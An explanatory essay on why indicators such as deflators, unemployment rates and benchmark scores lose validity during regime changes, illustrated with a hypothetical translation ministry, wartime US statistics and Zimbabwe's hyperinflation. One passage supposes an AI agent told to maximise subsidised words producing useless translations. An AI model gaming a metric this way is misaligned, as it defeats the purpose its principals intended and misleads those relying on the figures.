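# Which indicators stay valid through a transformative AI transition

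## What makes an indicator valid and six ways it can fail

An indicator is a regularly recorded number that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. Gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the goods and services an economy produces, is an indicator of prosperity, and a test score is an indicator of what a pupil or an AI system can do. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines the term similarly and notes that many people use it more loosely, for any data on social conditions.

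Every indicator, in the strict sense, has a target and a link. The target is what the reader wants to know about, such as prosperity or ability. The link is the assumed relation that lets the reader infer the target from the indicator. An indicator is valid as long as its movements still support the inference people use it for, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

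The link between an indicator and what it is meant to measure depends on particular conditions. A regime change is a change in technology, policy or behaviour large enough to alter the relations between measured quantities. Wars and hyperinflations are familiar examples. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, would be a regime change for many indicators at once, including those that governments and researchers would use to tell whether the transition had begun.

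### Money, prices and a ministry that counts words

Economic statistics mostly start from amounts of money, because invoices are easier to collect than counts of things. A nominal value is an amount of money at the prices of the day. It can rise because people bought more or because prices went up. To separate these, statisticians build a price index. They choose a basket of goods, record its cost each year and express that cost as a percentage of the cost in a base year. If the basket cost 200 euros in the base year and costs 220 now, the index is 110. Dividing a nominal value by the index and multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of quantity at base-year prices. A price index used this way is called a deflator, and real GDP is an economy's output after deflators have removed the price changes.

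Suppose a ministry wants to know how much translation its country produces. It cannot count the words, but it knows that buyers spend 100 million euros a year and translators charge 0.10 euros a word, so it infers an output of 1 billion words. Then AI cuts the price to 0.01 euros a word, and buyers order 5 billion words. Spending falls to 50 million euros. If the ministry's deflator still assumes the old price, the ministry will infer that output halved to 500 million words, when it actually rose fivefold.

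| | Before AI | After AI, in fact | After AI, with the old deflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (euros) | 100 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Price per word (euros) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Output (words) | 1 billion | 5 billion | 0.5 billion |

The ministry reports that output has halved when it has risen fivefold. The reported figure is too low by a factor of ten because the deflator missed a tenfold fall in price. The spending figure is still correct, so a finance minister can keep using it to see what translation costs the country.

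### Lucas, Goodhart, Campbell and the psychometricians

Economists and psychologists studied how the link between an indicator and what it measures can break long before AI made this a concern. Four of their ideas come up frequently, and writers often confuse them with one another.

The Lucas critique concerns the large statistical models with which economists forecast national economies after the Second World War. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the standard model as

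y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x the outside influences on it (including policy), and ε random shocks. The parameters θ are fixed numbers that the economist estimates from past data, such as the share of an extra euro of income that households spend. To compare two policies, the economist puts in two different paths for x and leaves θ alone. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions people made based on what they expected, and that their expectations depend on policy. He argued that the model consists of people's best decision rules, and that these rules change when the pattern of events people face changes, so a change of policy changes the model.

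The effect can be large. Earlier researchers had estimated how a tax credit for new equipment affects investment, implicitly assuming that firms believed the credit was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end will buy equipment sooner to get it. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit changes the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

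Lucas's other well-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, sellers who see the price of their own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it is up or all prices are rising, so surprise inflation leads them to produce more. Data from a period of steady average inflation will show what looks like a dependable trade-off. But even if those data are accurate, a government that tries to exploit the trade-off by holding inflation permanently higher gets no lasting gain in output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate.

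Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods. He attributed this to forecasters refitting their equations, adjusting them after a run of errors, and rarely checking them against the data for 1929 to 1946. In effect, they treated θ as drifting. If θ drifts, a model can forecast the next quarter well, but its long-run policy simulations have, in Lucas's account, infinite variance. He adds in a footnote that some of the drift is unrelated to policy, since technology also shifts the relations between inputs and output, probably in a way that a random walk describes well. This footnote matters more for AI than it did in 1976. Refitting on recent data will keep an indicator usable if technology moves θ by small steps in no particular direction, but a tenfold price fall, all in one direction and within a few years, is hard to regard as drift of that kind.

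Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) described the experience that followed as troublesome. Charles Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to restrain inflation by controlling the money stock. Each country chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to control events. He meant it half as a joke, and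 says he based it on limited observation.

Some later evidence fits Goodhart's remark but doesn't prove its mechanism. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports a 1985 comparison by Andersen of several developed economies. In each one, the money measure on which policy focused related to the wider economy differently from the other measures. Chance could also produce this result. If a central bank picks the measure with the steadiest past relation to the economy, some of that steadiness will be due to chance and won't last, whether or not anyone reacts to the policy.

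Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means a goal that somebody has to meet, not the target of an indicator as defined above. The law's meaning has broadened considerably since it was first stated. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suspect that the name has become ambiguous, and they distinguish several ways in which heavy optimisation of a metric goes wrong.

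There is some exact theory of deliberate manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider an analyst who fits a prediction formula to honest data, after which the people it is applied to alter its inputs at a cost to themselves. In a simplified version, the formula puts weight b on an input, each unit of predicted score is worth $1 to the person, and shifting the input by m costs (c/2)m² dollars. The person keeps shifting the input until the extra cost, cm, equals the extra gain, b. So m = b/c, and the prediction rises by b × m = b²/c. If all inputs are equally costly to fake, the total bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. One input with a weight of 1 gives a bias of 1/c, while ten inputs with weights of 0.1 give a tenth of that. The result depends on the cost of faking. If the cost depends on the percentage change in an input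 instead of the absolute change, Hennessy and Goodhart find that the standard statistical methods for shrinking weights are the wrong remedy.

Campbell's law is slightly older. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. He stated what he called two pessimistic laws. The more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator tends to damage the activity it is meant to monitor.

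Campbell's police example shows both corruption of the indicator and harm to the process it measures. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for admitting to more old, unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, and this made the justice itself worse. In Texarkana, a school programme paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to its questions. Campbell still thought such tests useful where teachers were teaching normally. This again shows that validity depends on use, since the payment scheme changed what scores on the same test meant.

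Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His best evidence may be his comparison of votes and census counts in Chicago. People trusted the census more, and he thought they were right to, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, but until recently nobody had used the census for much.

Measurement invariance comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and asks whether the same score means the same thing in both groups or both periods. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, take their definition from the psychometrician Mellenbergh: the association between test scores and the underlying trait must not depend on the group a person belongs to or on the occasion of the test. With X for the score, T for the trait and G for the group or period,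 the condition is

P(X | T, G) = P(X | T).

Once T is known, learning G should not change the odds of any score. Psychologists test for this in stages, which *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire* sets out. First, the questions must group together in the same way in both populations. Next, each question must be as sensitive to the trait in one population as in the other. Finally, people in both must start to answer "yes" to each question at the same level of the trait. Only then can a researcher attribute a difference in average scores to a difference in the trait. Van De Schoot and colleagues report that strict forms of invariance rarely hold and that researchers often compare the averages anyway. Newer methods tolerate small discrepancies, which seems a more realistic standard.

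Soldiers' answers to a stress questionnaire show how measurement invariance can be lost across a break. Lommen, van de Schoot and Engelhard (2014), in *The experience of traumatic events disrupts the measurement invariance*, gave 249 Dutch soldiers the same 17-item questionnaire on posttraumatic stress before and after a deployment to Afghanistan. The thresholds of 11 items changed significantly. After deployment, soldiers reported being constantly on guard at a lower overall level of stress than before (the threshold fell from 0.83 to 0.33), and reported intrusive memories only at a much higher level (the threshold rose from 0.22 to 1.41). The same total score before and after deployment could therefore reflect quite different states of mind. Nine thresholds also changed in a second sample of 305 soldiers sent to Iraq. Before deployment, the Afghanistan group answered about whichever life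 event troubled them most, and afterwards they answered about the deployment, so the instructions may account for part of the shift. Lommen and colleagues advise researchers to treat the two scores as measures of different things.

The same problem affects the long rise in IQ scores across generations, known as the Flynn effect. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, analysed five sets of test results, including Dutch adult scores from 1967 and 1999, and rejected invariance between generations. Some subtests showed a uniform bias and others did not. Later generations scored higher, but we cannot interpret the whole gain as higher intelligence. *Position* (2025) extends the argument to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of exam questions from many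 subjects. A model trained heavily on law can have a higher average score than one that is better at chemistry, so equal totals need not mean equal ability. *Position* accepts that the ranking is still useful for comparing models and encouraging competition, but objects to treating the score as a measurement.

The four ideas differ in what has to happen for the link to break. Under the Lucas critique, it breaks because people respond sensibly to a new policy, even if they have never heard of the indicator. Goodhart's law requires somebody to use the number for control. Campbell's law has the same trigger but also involves harm to the target. Measurement invariance is a condition that researchers can test when they have many answers from each person, and it doesn't specify a cause. No comparable test exists for a spending total, because it is a single number, so the ministry would have to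 check the link by counting some words.

### Six failures in one ministry

None of the four ideas is mainly about sudden new technology, and some ordinary measurement problems fall outside all four. A wider list includes six ways an indicator can fail: the link between the indicator and what it is meant to measure shifts; people or systems optimise for the number; the measured population changes; categories or boundaries stop fitting; the instrument hits its ceiling; or data arrive too late or stop being collected. All six can affect the translation ministry.

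The table above shows the shifting link failure. Spending indicated output only because the price per word stayed constant. The deflator might still use the old price if, for example, a statistical office takes its prices from human translators' rate cards. A new price survey would fix this, because dividing 50 million euros by the current price of 0.01 euros per word gives the correct output, until the price changes again.

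Suppose the ministry now stops measuring spending and instead counts translated words, paying agencies a small subsidy for each one. Machine translation costs next to nothing, so agencies translate product manuals into languages that no customer reads. The count climbs from 5 billion to 8 billion while useful output stays at 5 billion. If the agencies also move their editors from checking contracts to running the machine translation, the useful translations get worse, as Campbell would have predicted. This could happen without anyone intending it, because an AI agent told to maximise subsidised words could start translating the manuals by itself.

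A change in the measured population can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose nine-tenths of the original billion words were ordinary text at 0.09 euros a word and one-tenth was certified legal text at 0.19, for an average of 0.10. After AI, clients run ordinary text through software themselves. Translation firms, the only businesses in the ministry's survey, keep only the certified work, 100 million words. The survey's average price rises from 0.10 to 0.19, although no firm has raised a price. If the ministry puts that average into its deflator, it will divide 50 million euros by 0.19 and report about 260 million words, one-nineteenth of the true figure.

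Surveying every business in the country would not be enough if the spending categories no longer fit. Of the 50 million euros, 19 million pays for certified work and 31 million for machine translation. Once machine translation is included in an office-software subscription, accountants correctly record the 31 million as software spending. Recorded translation spending then falls to 19 million euros. Dividing that by the correct price per word for certified work gives 100 million words, which is accurate for what remains in the category but is only one-fiftieth of the country's output. When a free assistant does the translating, there is no payment to record.

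The fifth failure is the ceiling, the level above which an instrument records all values as the same. Suppose the ministry's form asks businesses to tick a size bracket, and the top bracket is "more than 10 million words a year". Hardly any translation firm used to reach it, but now an agency with 20 million words and a software company with 2 billion tick the same box. As more businesses reach the top bracket, the results flatten out, and a reader who sees only the results cannot tell whether growth has stopped or is continuing above the range the form can record. A fixed exam has the same defect once most candidates get everything right.

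Last comes delay, and its cost has a simple formula. Let a quantity double every D months, so that its value at month t is Q(t) = Q(0) × 2^(t/D). If the figure that people read is L months old, they are looking at Q(t − L), which equals Q(t) × 2^(−L/D). The true current value is therefore larger than the published one by a factor of

2^(L/D).

A delay in reporting hardly matters for a quantity that grows slowly. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and a figure twelve months old understates it by 2%. If translation output grows steadily from 1 billion to 5 billion words in two years, a figure twelve months old is too low by a factor of about 2.2. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has reported that the length of the tasks these systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate (D = 3.6 months), a figure is too low by a factor of about 1.8 after three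 months and about 10 after twelve.

Readers can in principle correct a late figure by multiplying it, but only if they know the doubling time D for the months they have no data on. If the doubling time had lengthened to 7.2 months during the unseen year, the right multiplier would be about 3.2, and multiplying by 10 would give a result about three times too high. The lag L is counted from the time of measurement, so an annual total published three months after the year ends describes, on average, a point about nine months before publication.

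A series can also end. The ministry's false reading makes this more likely, because officials who believe that translation has shrunk by half have a defensible reason to cut the translation survey.

### Questions to ask of any indicator

1. What relation connects this number to the target, and has anyone checked it since the technology, the policy or people's expectations changed?
2. Who gains if the number moves, how cheaply could a person or an AI system move it without moving the target, and would the attempt damage the target?
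3. Are the people, firms or systems behind today's figure the same kind as those behind the earlier one, and who has left or never entered the count?
4. Would the activity still fall under the same heading if it took its new form, came inside another product or cost nothing?
5. How close are current readings to the highest value the instrument can register?
6. How many months old is the figure, how fast does the target double, and who could decide to stop collecting it?

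## What failed and what survived in war economies and hyperinflations

Wars and hyperinflations have broken economic statistics often enough that we can apply the six questions to real cases. The United States between 1940 and 1946 is a fairly mild case. The government fixed prices, rationed goods and drafted 10 million people, but its statistical offices kept working, and economists could check the figures after the war. In Zimbabwe in 2008, the currency was eventually losing about half its value every day, and the government stopped publishing inflation figures.

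### Hidden inflation in the United States

American price controls ran from early 1942 to mid-1946. A controlled price is a legal maximum, so a shopkeeper who charges more has reason to hide it from the people compiling the price index. But much of the concealment was possible without breaking the law. Friedman and Schwartz (1980), in *World War II Inflation, September 1939–August 1948*, describe sellers who lowered quality, dropped discounts, cut services that had been included, or concentrated on products with generous legal maximums. They thought the outright black market was perhaps the least important way of evading the controls. Where the controls held, goods ran short. A customer who had to settle for a worse cut of meat at the same price was in effect paying more, but no index recorded the increase.

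The controls capped the price index, since hardly any recorded price could exceed the legal maximum. Recorded wholesale prices rose 9% a year before America entered the war, 4% a year from December 1941 to January 1946, and 16% a year after that. Friedman and Schwartz regard the 1946 jump as mostly an "unveiling" of increases that had already happened. They still thought it likely that prices rose more slowly during the war than before or after it, so in their view the index ranked the three periods correctly but misstated the differences between them.

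*Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs, 1992) collects economists' later estimates of how much inflation the official figures missed. Hugh Rockoff, an economic historian, concluded in 1978 that the consumer price index was 4.8 to 7.3% too low in June 1946, just before the controls lapsed. He suspected that the true error was larger, because evasion was probably worse for goods outside the index. Three other estimates concern the deflator for the whole national product: one by Rockoff and Geofrey Mills, one by Friedman and Schwartz, and one by Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting.

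| Shortfall of the official deflator (%) | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and Rockoff | 2.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Friedman and Schwartz | 3.7 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Kuznets | 11.1 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 2.2 |

All three estimates show the gap widening under the controls and closing when the controls ended. But Kuznets's figures for the war years are more than twice those of Mills and Rockoff, a large disagreement given good records and decades of hindsight.

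An error of this size can determine whether living standards appear to have risen or fallen. With 1939 as 100, consumer spending per head in 1944 was 153 and Friedman and Schwartz's corrected price index was 150, so real consumption per head was 153 / 150 × 100 = 102. The official price index, 7.7% lower, would have given about 110. Real consumption per head in 1941, before the controls, was 108.7. Americans therefore consumed slightly more per head in 1944 than in 1941 by official prices, but about 6% less by corrected prices. In 1946 the corrected figure rose sharply to 126.

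Higgs thinks that even the corrected figures make the war years look better than they were. The corrected deflator includes munitions, whose prices rose much less than those of civilian goods. No deflator accounts for the hours people spent in queues, the crowded lodgings near the new factories, or the repairs that landlords stopped making under rent control.

The historian Harold Vatter made a good objection to the per-head figures. Nearly five million people left the civilian population between 1941 and 1944, so consumption per civilian did better than consumption per American. The total population grew by a little over 3%, so a 6% fall per head means that total consumption fell by roughly 3%. The number of civilians fell by nearly 4%, so consumption per civilian hardly changed, even with Friedman and Schwartz's prices. This estimate slightly overstates civilian consumption, because soldiers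 bought things too. Higgs concedes the point but finds it unsettling, because it describes civilians doing better by sending millions of others into the army. There was no consumer boom by either measure. Whether consumption per head fell depends on whether the measured population includes soldiers.

### Does a tank count as output?

Even with better prices, statisticians would still have had to decide what wartime national product should measure. National accountants count final goods and leave out intermediate ones, so they count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. A tank could count as an intermediate good too, since people want it to protect the country and not for its own sake.

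According to Higgs, Kuznets held that in peacetime, government spending belongs in national product only if it provides goods to consumers or adds to the country's capital. He made an exception for a war of survival, because victory then mattered at least as much as individual welfare, but he insisted that the exception was temporary. Most economists kept counting military spending after World War II, when the Cold War kept it high. William Nordhaus and James Tobin later removed all defence spending from their measure of economic welfare because they considered it a regrettable necessity.

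Kuznets also thought that the Commerce Department, which compiled the official figures, had allowed too little for inflation and had dealt badly with the falling relative price of munitions. Aircraft get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience, so valuing every aircraft at an early, high price exaggerates the growth of output. Higgs's own series goes further than any of Kuznets's by removing all military spending.

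| Real national product (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 version | 126.9 | 192.7 | 189.1 | 153.1 |
| Kuznets, war goods repriced, soldiers' pay left out | 121.8 | 135.8 | 139.4 | 151.0 |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 121.7 | 122.1 | 125.6 | 146.5 |
| Higgs, no military spending | 119.4 | 105.4 | 114.3 | 144.8 |

The highest of the four figures for real output in 1944 is 1.8 times the lowest. From 1945 to 1946, as peace came, real output fell by 19% or rose by 27%, depending on the definition. But from 1941 to 1946 all four series grew by 20% to 24%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the series share much of their peacetime data. Still, comparing two years outside the controlled period would have given nearly the same answer with any of them.

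Higgs argues that the United States had a command economy by the beginning of 1943, and that one cannot compare its figures with those from the market economies before and after. An accountant has to weight tanks and bread by price to add them together, and the weights mean something only if prices reflect what buyers would give up and what goods cost to make. But in wartime the authorities decided what factories produced, whatever the price. Contemporaries had similar worries. Kuznets thought it impossible to directly construct a price index for war products that covered both the pre-war and the war years, partly because many of the weapons had not existed before.

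Some economists reply that real GNP (gross national product, a close relative of GDP) can still serve as an index of production, even if it is a poor guide to welfare. Higgs rejects this because every national total involves valuation. He is right that the total needs weights, but the reply has some merit. A planner could use a series that included munitions to estimate roughly how much industrial effort the country was making, while a series without them would leave out the war effort entirely. Another objection is that Higgs deducts too much, because some military buildings and machines later served civilian industry. He accepts this and puts the right answer somewhere between his own series and Kuznets's peacetime one. The choice hardly matters for 1946, when the two series differ by about 1%.

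On living standards, later writers have tended to side with Higgs. An economic historian writing on VoxEU, an economic research site, calls war production a tremendous accomplishment but finds ample evidence in Higgs that Americans were not better off. *Pecuniary Incentives to Work in the U.S. during World War II*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, adds some support. It finds that real after-tax wages were lower during the war than before or after it, so pay doesn't easily explain the large rise in civilian work. Higgs does grant that civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s, and that full employment relieved a lot of anxiety.

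### What conscription did to the unemployment rate

US unemployment fell from 14.6% of the civilian labour force in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. The figure may well have accurately measured the share of civilians looking for work. People also read it as a sign of prosperity, but it was no longer a reliable one because the government had moved so many people into the armed forces, which the figure excludes.

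The number of unemployed fell by 7.45 million between 1940 and 1944, while the armed forces grew by 10.87 million. Higgs calculates that the armed forces gained 146 people for every 100 fewer unemployed. If people on emergency government work schemes count as employed in 1940, as the economist Michael Darby proposed, the ratio is 235 to 100. A draft on that scale was bound to lower the unemployment rate, whichever theory of the economy is right. The fall therefore cannot be evidence that deficit spending cured the Depression, although many textbooks used it that way.

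Higgs proposes a different measure, the labour force residuum, which is the percentage of the whole labour force, soldiers included, that is either unemployed or working for the war effort. It was 17.6% in 1940, above 40% from 1943 to 1945, and 11.5% in 1946. The rest of the labour force was producing for civilians. The draft doesn't distort the measure, because an unemployed person who joins the army is still counted in it. Anyone who thinks defending the country was worthwhile will not see it as a measure of waste.

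### Tanks, hours and share prices

Physical counts remained more reliable during the war than any measure in dollars. Between mid-1940 and mid-1945 American factories made 86,338 tanks, 297,000 aircraft, 17.4 million rifles, carbines and sidearms, and 41.4 billion rounds of small-arms ammunition. These figures need no deflator, and a general could use them to judge whether there would be enough tanks. But they do not measure whether a tank of 1944 was better than one of 1941, and they provide no way to add tanks to refrigerators, so they cannot show whether total output rose. A count is also easy to inflate when someone is rewarded for it, although this is harder when an army has to use the tanks.

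Hours worked also remained a reliable measure. The average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and civilian employment rose from 47.6% to 57.9% of the population aged 14 and over. Injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by more than 30% by 1943. These figures help to interpret the rise in output, because they show that some of it came from extra effort. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) compares the wartime rise in output with the large increases in labour and capital, and concludes that the war lowered productivity. The hours in such a calculation are fairly reliable, but the output figure is less so because any error in the deflator distorts it, and measured productivity with it.

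Higgs also relies on share prices, because investors were risking their own money. The Standard & Poor's index fell 28% between 1939 and 1942 while company profits were rising. It then gained 37% in the two years to 1946, although profits were below their 1944 peak. He infers that investors expected little from a war economy and much from peace. That seems plausible for 1945 and 1946, but the low prices of 1942 could equally reflect fear of losing the war, and the market began to recover in 1943, as the fighting turned in the Allies' favour.

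### When money loses value within days

In the American case, the dollar remained a usable unit and the corrections were a few per cent or a little over ten. In a hyperinflation, the currency stops being a usable unit. The economist Phillip Cagan set the usual threshold in 1956 at a price rise of at least 50% a month. Over twelve months, that multiplies prices by 1.5¹², or about 130, which matches the annual rate of 12,875% in Hanke (2008). Steve Hanke, a Johns Hopkins University economist who has catalogued these episodes, now also requires the rate to stay above 50% for at least 30 consecutive days, according to a text from the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

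Cagan's theory concerns real money balances, meaning what the money people hold would buy. If M is the amount of money and P the price level, real balances are m = M/P. At 50% inflation a month, cash in a drawer loses a third of its purchasing power by the end of the month, so people get rid of it quickly. Cagan wrote this as

ln m = γ − απᵉ,

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect, α says how strongly they react to it and γ is a constant. Miller and Ndhlela (2019), in *Money Demand and Seignorage Maximization before the End of the Zimbabwean Dollar*, estimated α at about 0.85 for Zimbabwe, using monthly rates in which 1 means 100%. If expected inflation goes from 10% to 100% a month, real balances fall to e^(−0.85 × 0.9), or 47% of what they were.

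The money supply becomes an unreliable indicator of prices when real balances fall. The price level equals the money supply divided by real balances (P = M/m), so if a central bank increases the money supply tenfold while real balances halve, prices rise twentyfold. The link between money and prices breaks because, as Lucas argued, people change their behaviour when they come to expect a different policy. Officials may also mistake the fall in real balances for a shortage of money and print more.

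The same theory can help expose a bad price index. When Miller and Ndhlela divided Zimbabwe's money supply by the official consumer price index, real balances looked roughly flat between 1999 and 2008. People would hardly have kept holding as much of a currency that was losing value so fast. Price controls, which at times covered up to 70% of the goods in the index, had probably held the official figures down. With a price measure from outside the controlled shops, real balances fell as the theory predicts.

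Even an honest monthly index becomes hard to interpret when prices rise this fast. In the best-known case, Germany in 1923, Benati suggests that the invasion of the Ruhr pushed the economy into explosive inflation. Prices rose by 29,500% in October, doubling every 3.7 days. A clerk who took a week to visit all the shops on a list would have recorded final prices almost four times as high as the first ones, for goods whose real cost had not changed. A monthly average would also have mostly reflected prices at the end of October, because the last 3.7 days contributed half of the sum of the daily prices. Zimbabwe had the same problem in 2008. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, described a new banknote that was worth US$50 on the street one Wednesday and less than $4 within a week.

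Lags do similar damage to tax revenue. People pay tax some time after they earn or sell something, and by then the money is worth less. Economists call this the Olivera-Tanzi effect, after Julio Olivera and Vito Tanzi. If someone owes an amount T, prices rise at a rate π each month and payment takes n months, the treasury receives a real value of

T / (1 + π)ⁿ.

If a tax is collected after a two-month delay, inflation of 5% a month leaves the state with 91% of the tax's original value, and inflation of 50% a month leaves it with 44%. In Germany in October 1923, a one-month delay would have left about a third of 1%. Real tax revenue can therefore collapse while people earn and sell as much as before, and a finance ministry that used it to measure lost trade would overestimate the slump. The ministry may then print money to fill the gap, which raises inflation and makes the next tax payment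 worth even less.

### Zimbabwe and the share with two prices

Zimbabwe had nearly all of these problems at once. The last official inflation figure of 2008 was for July, and the authorities did not release it until October. *On the Measurement of Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Kwok, 2009) estimates that prices rose 3,190% in August and 12,400% in September, or about 4,000-fold over the two months, so the July figure was useless as a guide to the present when it appeared. Even a faster statistics office would have struggled, because there was often no price in Zimbabwe dollars to collect. Conversable Economist's *Hyperinflation and the Zimbabwe Example* (2012) recounts that supermarket shelves were empty, petrol sold only in foreign currency and landlords often accepted groceries as rent.

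Hanke and Kwok got round this with a share. Old Mutual, an insurance and investment company, had shares trading in both Harare and London. A share gave its owner the same claim on the company in either city, so if investors can move shares freely, the two prices should differ only because of the currency. Their ratio then gives an exchange rate. The next step uses purchasing power parity, the principle that an exchange rate equals the ratio of the two countries' price levels:

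P(Zimbabwe) / P(US) = Zimbabwe dollars per US dollar.

When American prices barely move, a tenfold rise in the exchange rate implies a tenfold rise in Zimbabwean prices.

| | Start of month | End of month |
|---|---|---|
| Share price in Harare (Z$) | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| Share price in London (£) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Implied rate (Z$ per £) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| US$ per £ | 2 | 2 |
| Implied rate (Z$ per US$) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

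The share price in Harare rose only eightfold because the company lost a fifth of its value during the month. Dividing by the London price removes the effect of that loss and gives a tenfold change in the exchange rate, which implies monthly inflation of 900%.

Hanke and Kwok estimate that Zimbabwe's inflation peaked at 79.6 billion per cent a month in mid-November 2008, with prices doubling every 24.7 hours. Only Hungary's inflation in July 1946 had been worse. Zimbabwe's annual rate reached 89.7 sextillion per cent, but the figure depends heavily on when it is measured. The International Monetary Fund had published a peak of 500 billion per cent, and Hanke complains in the Cato Institute's *Zimbabwe’s Hyperinflation* that this is close to the annual rate for September. His November figure is 179 billion times as large.

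The method assumes that traders keep the two share prices in line and that the exchange rate tracks shop prices. Both assumptions were doubtful in 2008. Moneyness (2017), a blog about money, explains that when the share is more expensive in London, investors buy it in Harare, transfer it, sell it in London and repeat. But the government suspended such transfers in 2008, according to Pindula (2020), a Zimbabwean news site. The data were also thin. Miller and Ndhlela stopped their own analysis in March 2008, and the later share prices they obtained have large gaps from May to September and from November onwards, including at the peak.

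In 2008, a Zimbabwe dollar was worth far more as a banknote than in a bank account, because banknotes were so scarce. *Old Mutual Implied Rates and Hard Boiled Egg Index* (2008), a table emailed that September, valued one US dollar at about Z$800 in cash or Z$45,000 by bank transfer, a 56-fold difference. A single inflation rate cannot describe both cash and transfer prices unless they move together.

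*Estimating the Zimbabwe hyperinflation*, a blog post of August 2009, examines how far the estimated peak of 80 billion per cent a month could be wrong. Capital controls might distort the share-based exchange rate by a factor of ten, and demand for a safe store of value might push the US dollar to ten times what it was worth in the shops. Correcting for both would divide the estimate by a hundred, to 800 million per cent a month, still above the third-highest rate on record, Yugoslavia's 313 million in January 1994. The post objects to Hanke and Kwok's confidence but accepts their ranking. The argument can go a little further, because a constant error cancels out. If the method always makes the US dollar ten times too expensive, the opening and closing rates are both ten times too high and the inflation rate is still correct. The estimate is wrong only if the error changes between the two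 dates, which a sudden ban on share transfers could well cause.

The peak figure is therefore good evidence that Zimbabwe's inflation was among the two or three worst ever, but not that it reached exactly 79.6 billion per cent. The method is less reliable when inflation is lower. Moneyness reports that the London price stayed above the Harare price from 2010 to 2016, while Zimbabwe used US dollars, perhaps partly because the Harare shares were hard to sell. The Standard's *Zimbabwe's inflation puzzle* (2017) describes how Hanke used the same calculation in 2017 to put annual inflation at 332.62%, when the official figure was 0.78%. In The Chronicle's *ZimStats exposes Prof Hanke's misleading inflation rates*, Zimbabwe's statistics agency objects that speculation and company performance drive share prices but do not drive the price of goods in the same way. The agency is defending its own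 work and spends much of its statement attacking Hanke's motives, but this objection is reasonable. When people buy a share to get money out of the country, its price can soar while the price of bread does not. A distortion of two or three times is trivial against 80 billion per cent, but it can account for the whole of a 300% reading.

Officials also tried to suppress this indicator. According to Miller and Ndhlela, central bank staff monitored the share-based rate, and the bank's governor tried to close the stock exchange to stop people working out inflation from it. BloombergQuint's *Old Mutual’s Share Price Is Focus in Zimbabwe’s Currency War* reports that in June 2020 the government halted trading on the exchange in another attempt to eliminate the rate, which companies were using to set prices. The share price escaped official control for a while because nobody had designed it as a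 statistic. Once people relied on it, the last of the six questions, about who can stop the series, applied to it as much as to the consumer price index.

### Why some numbers survived

The indicators that remained usable mostly did not depend on the prices or currency that had failed. Tanks can be counted without dollar prices, and an hour of work is the same length under price controls. Old Mutual's London share price was in pounds and beyond the control of Zimbabwe's central bank, so comparing it with the Harare price gave a measure of the failing currency's value. Economists have tried using electricity consumption in a similar way for post-communist economies. These indicators each measured something narrow, and problems returned whenever someone tried to infer general prosperity from them.

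Zimbabwe's peak inflation was also measurable because the change was so much larger than any likely error. A very fast AI transition might be measurable for the same reason, but its beginning would be hard to detect. Growth might rise by only a percentage point or two at that stage, and errors as large as those in the wartime American deflator would hide the increase.

The comparison with automation is weak in two respects. American price controls lasted about four years, so economists could use the price jump of 1946 to judge what the index had missed. An economy transformed by AI may never return to conditions in which the old statistics worked. The errors may also run in the opposite direction. Price controls hid price increases and made output look too high, whereas a deflator that misses falling prices makes output look too low, as the translation ministry found.

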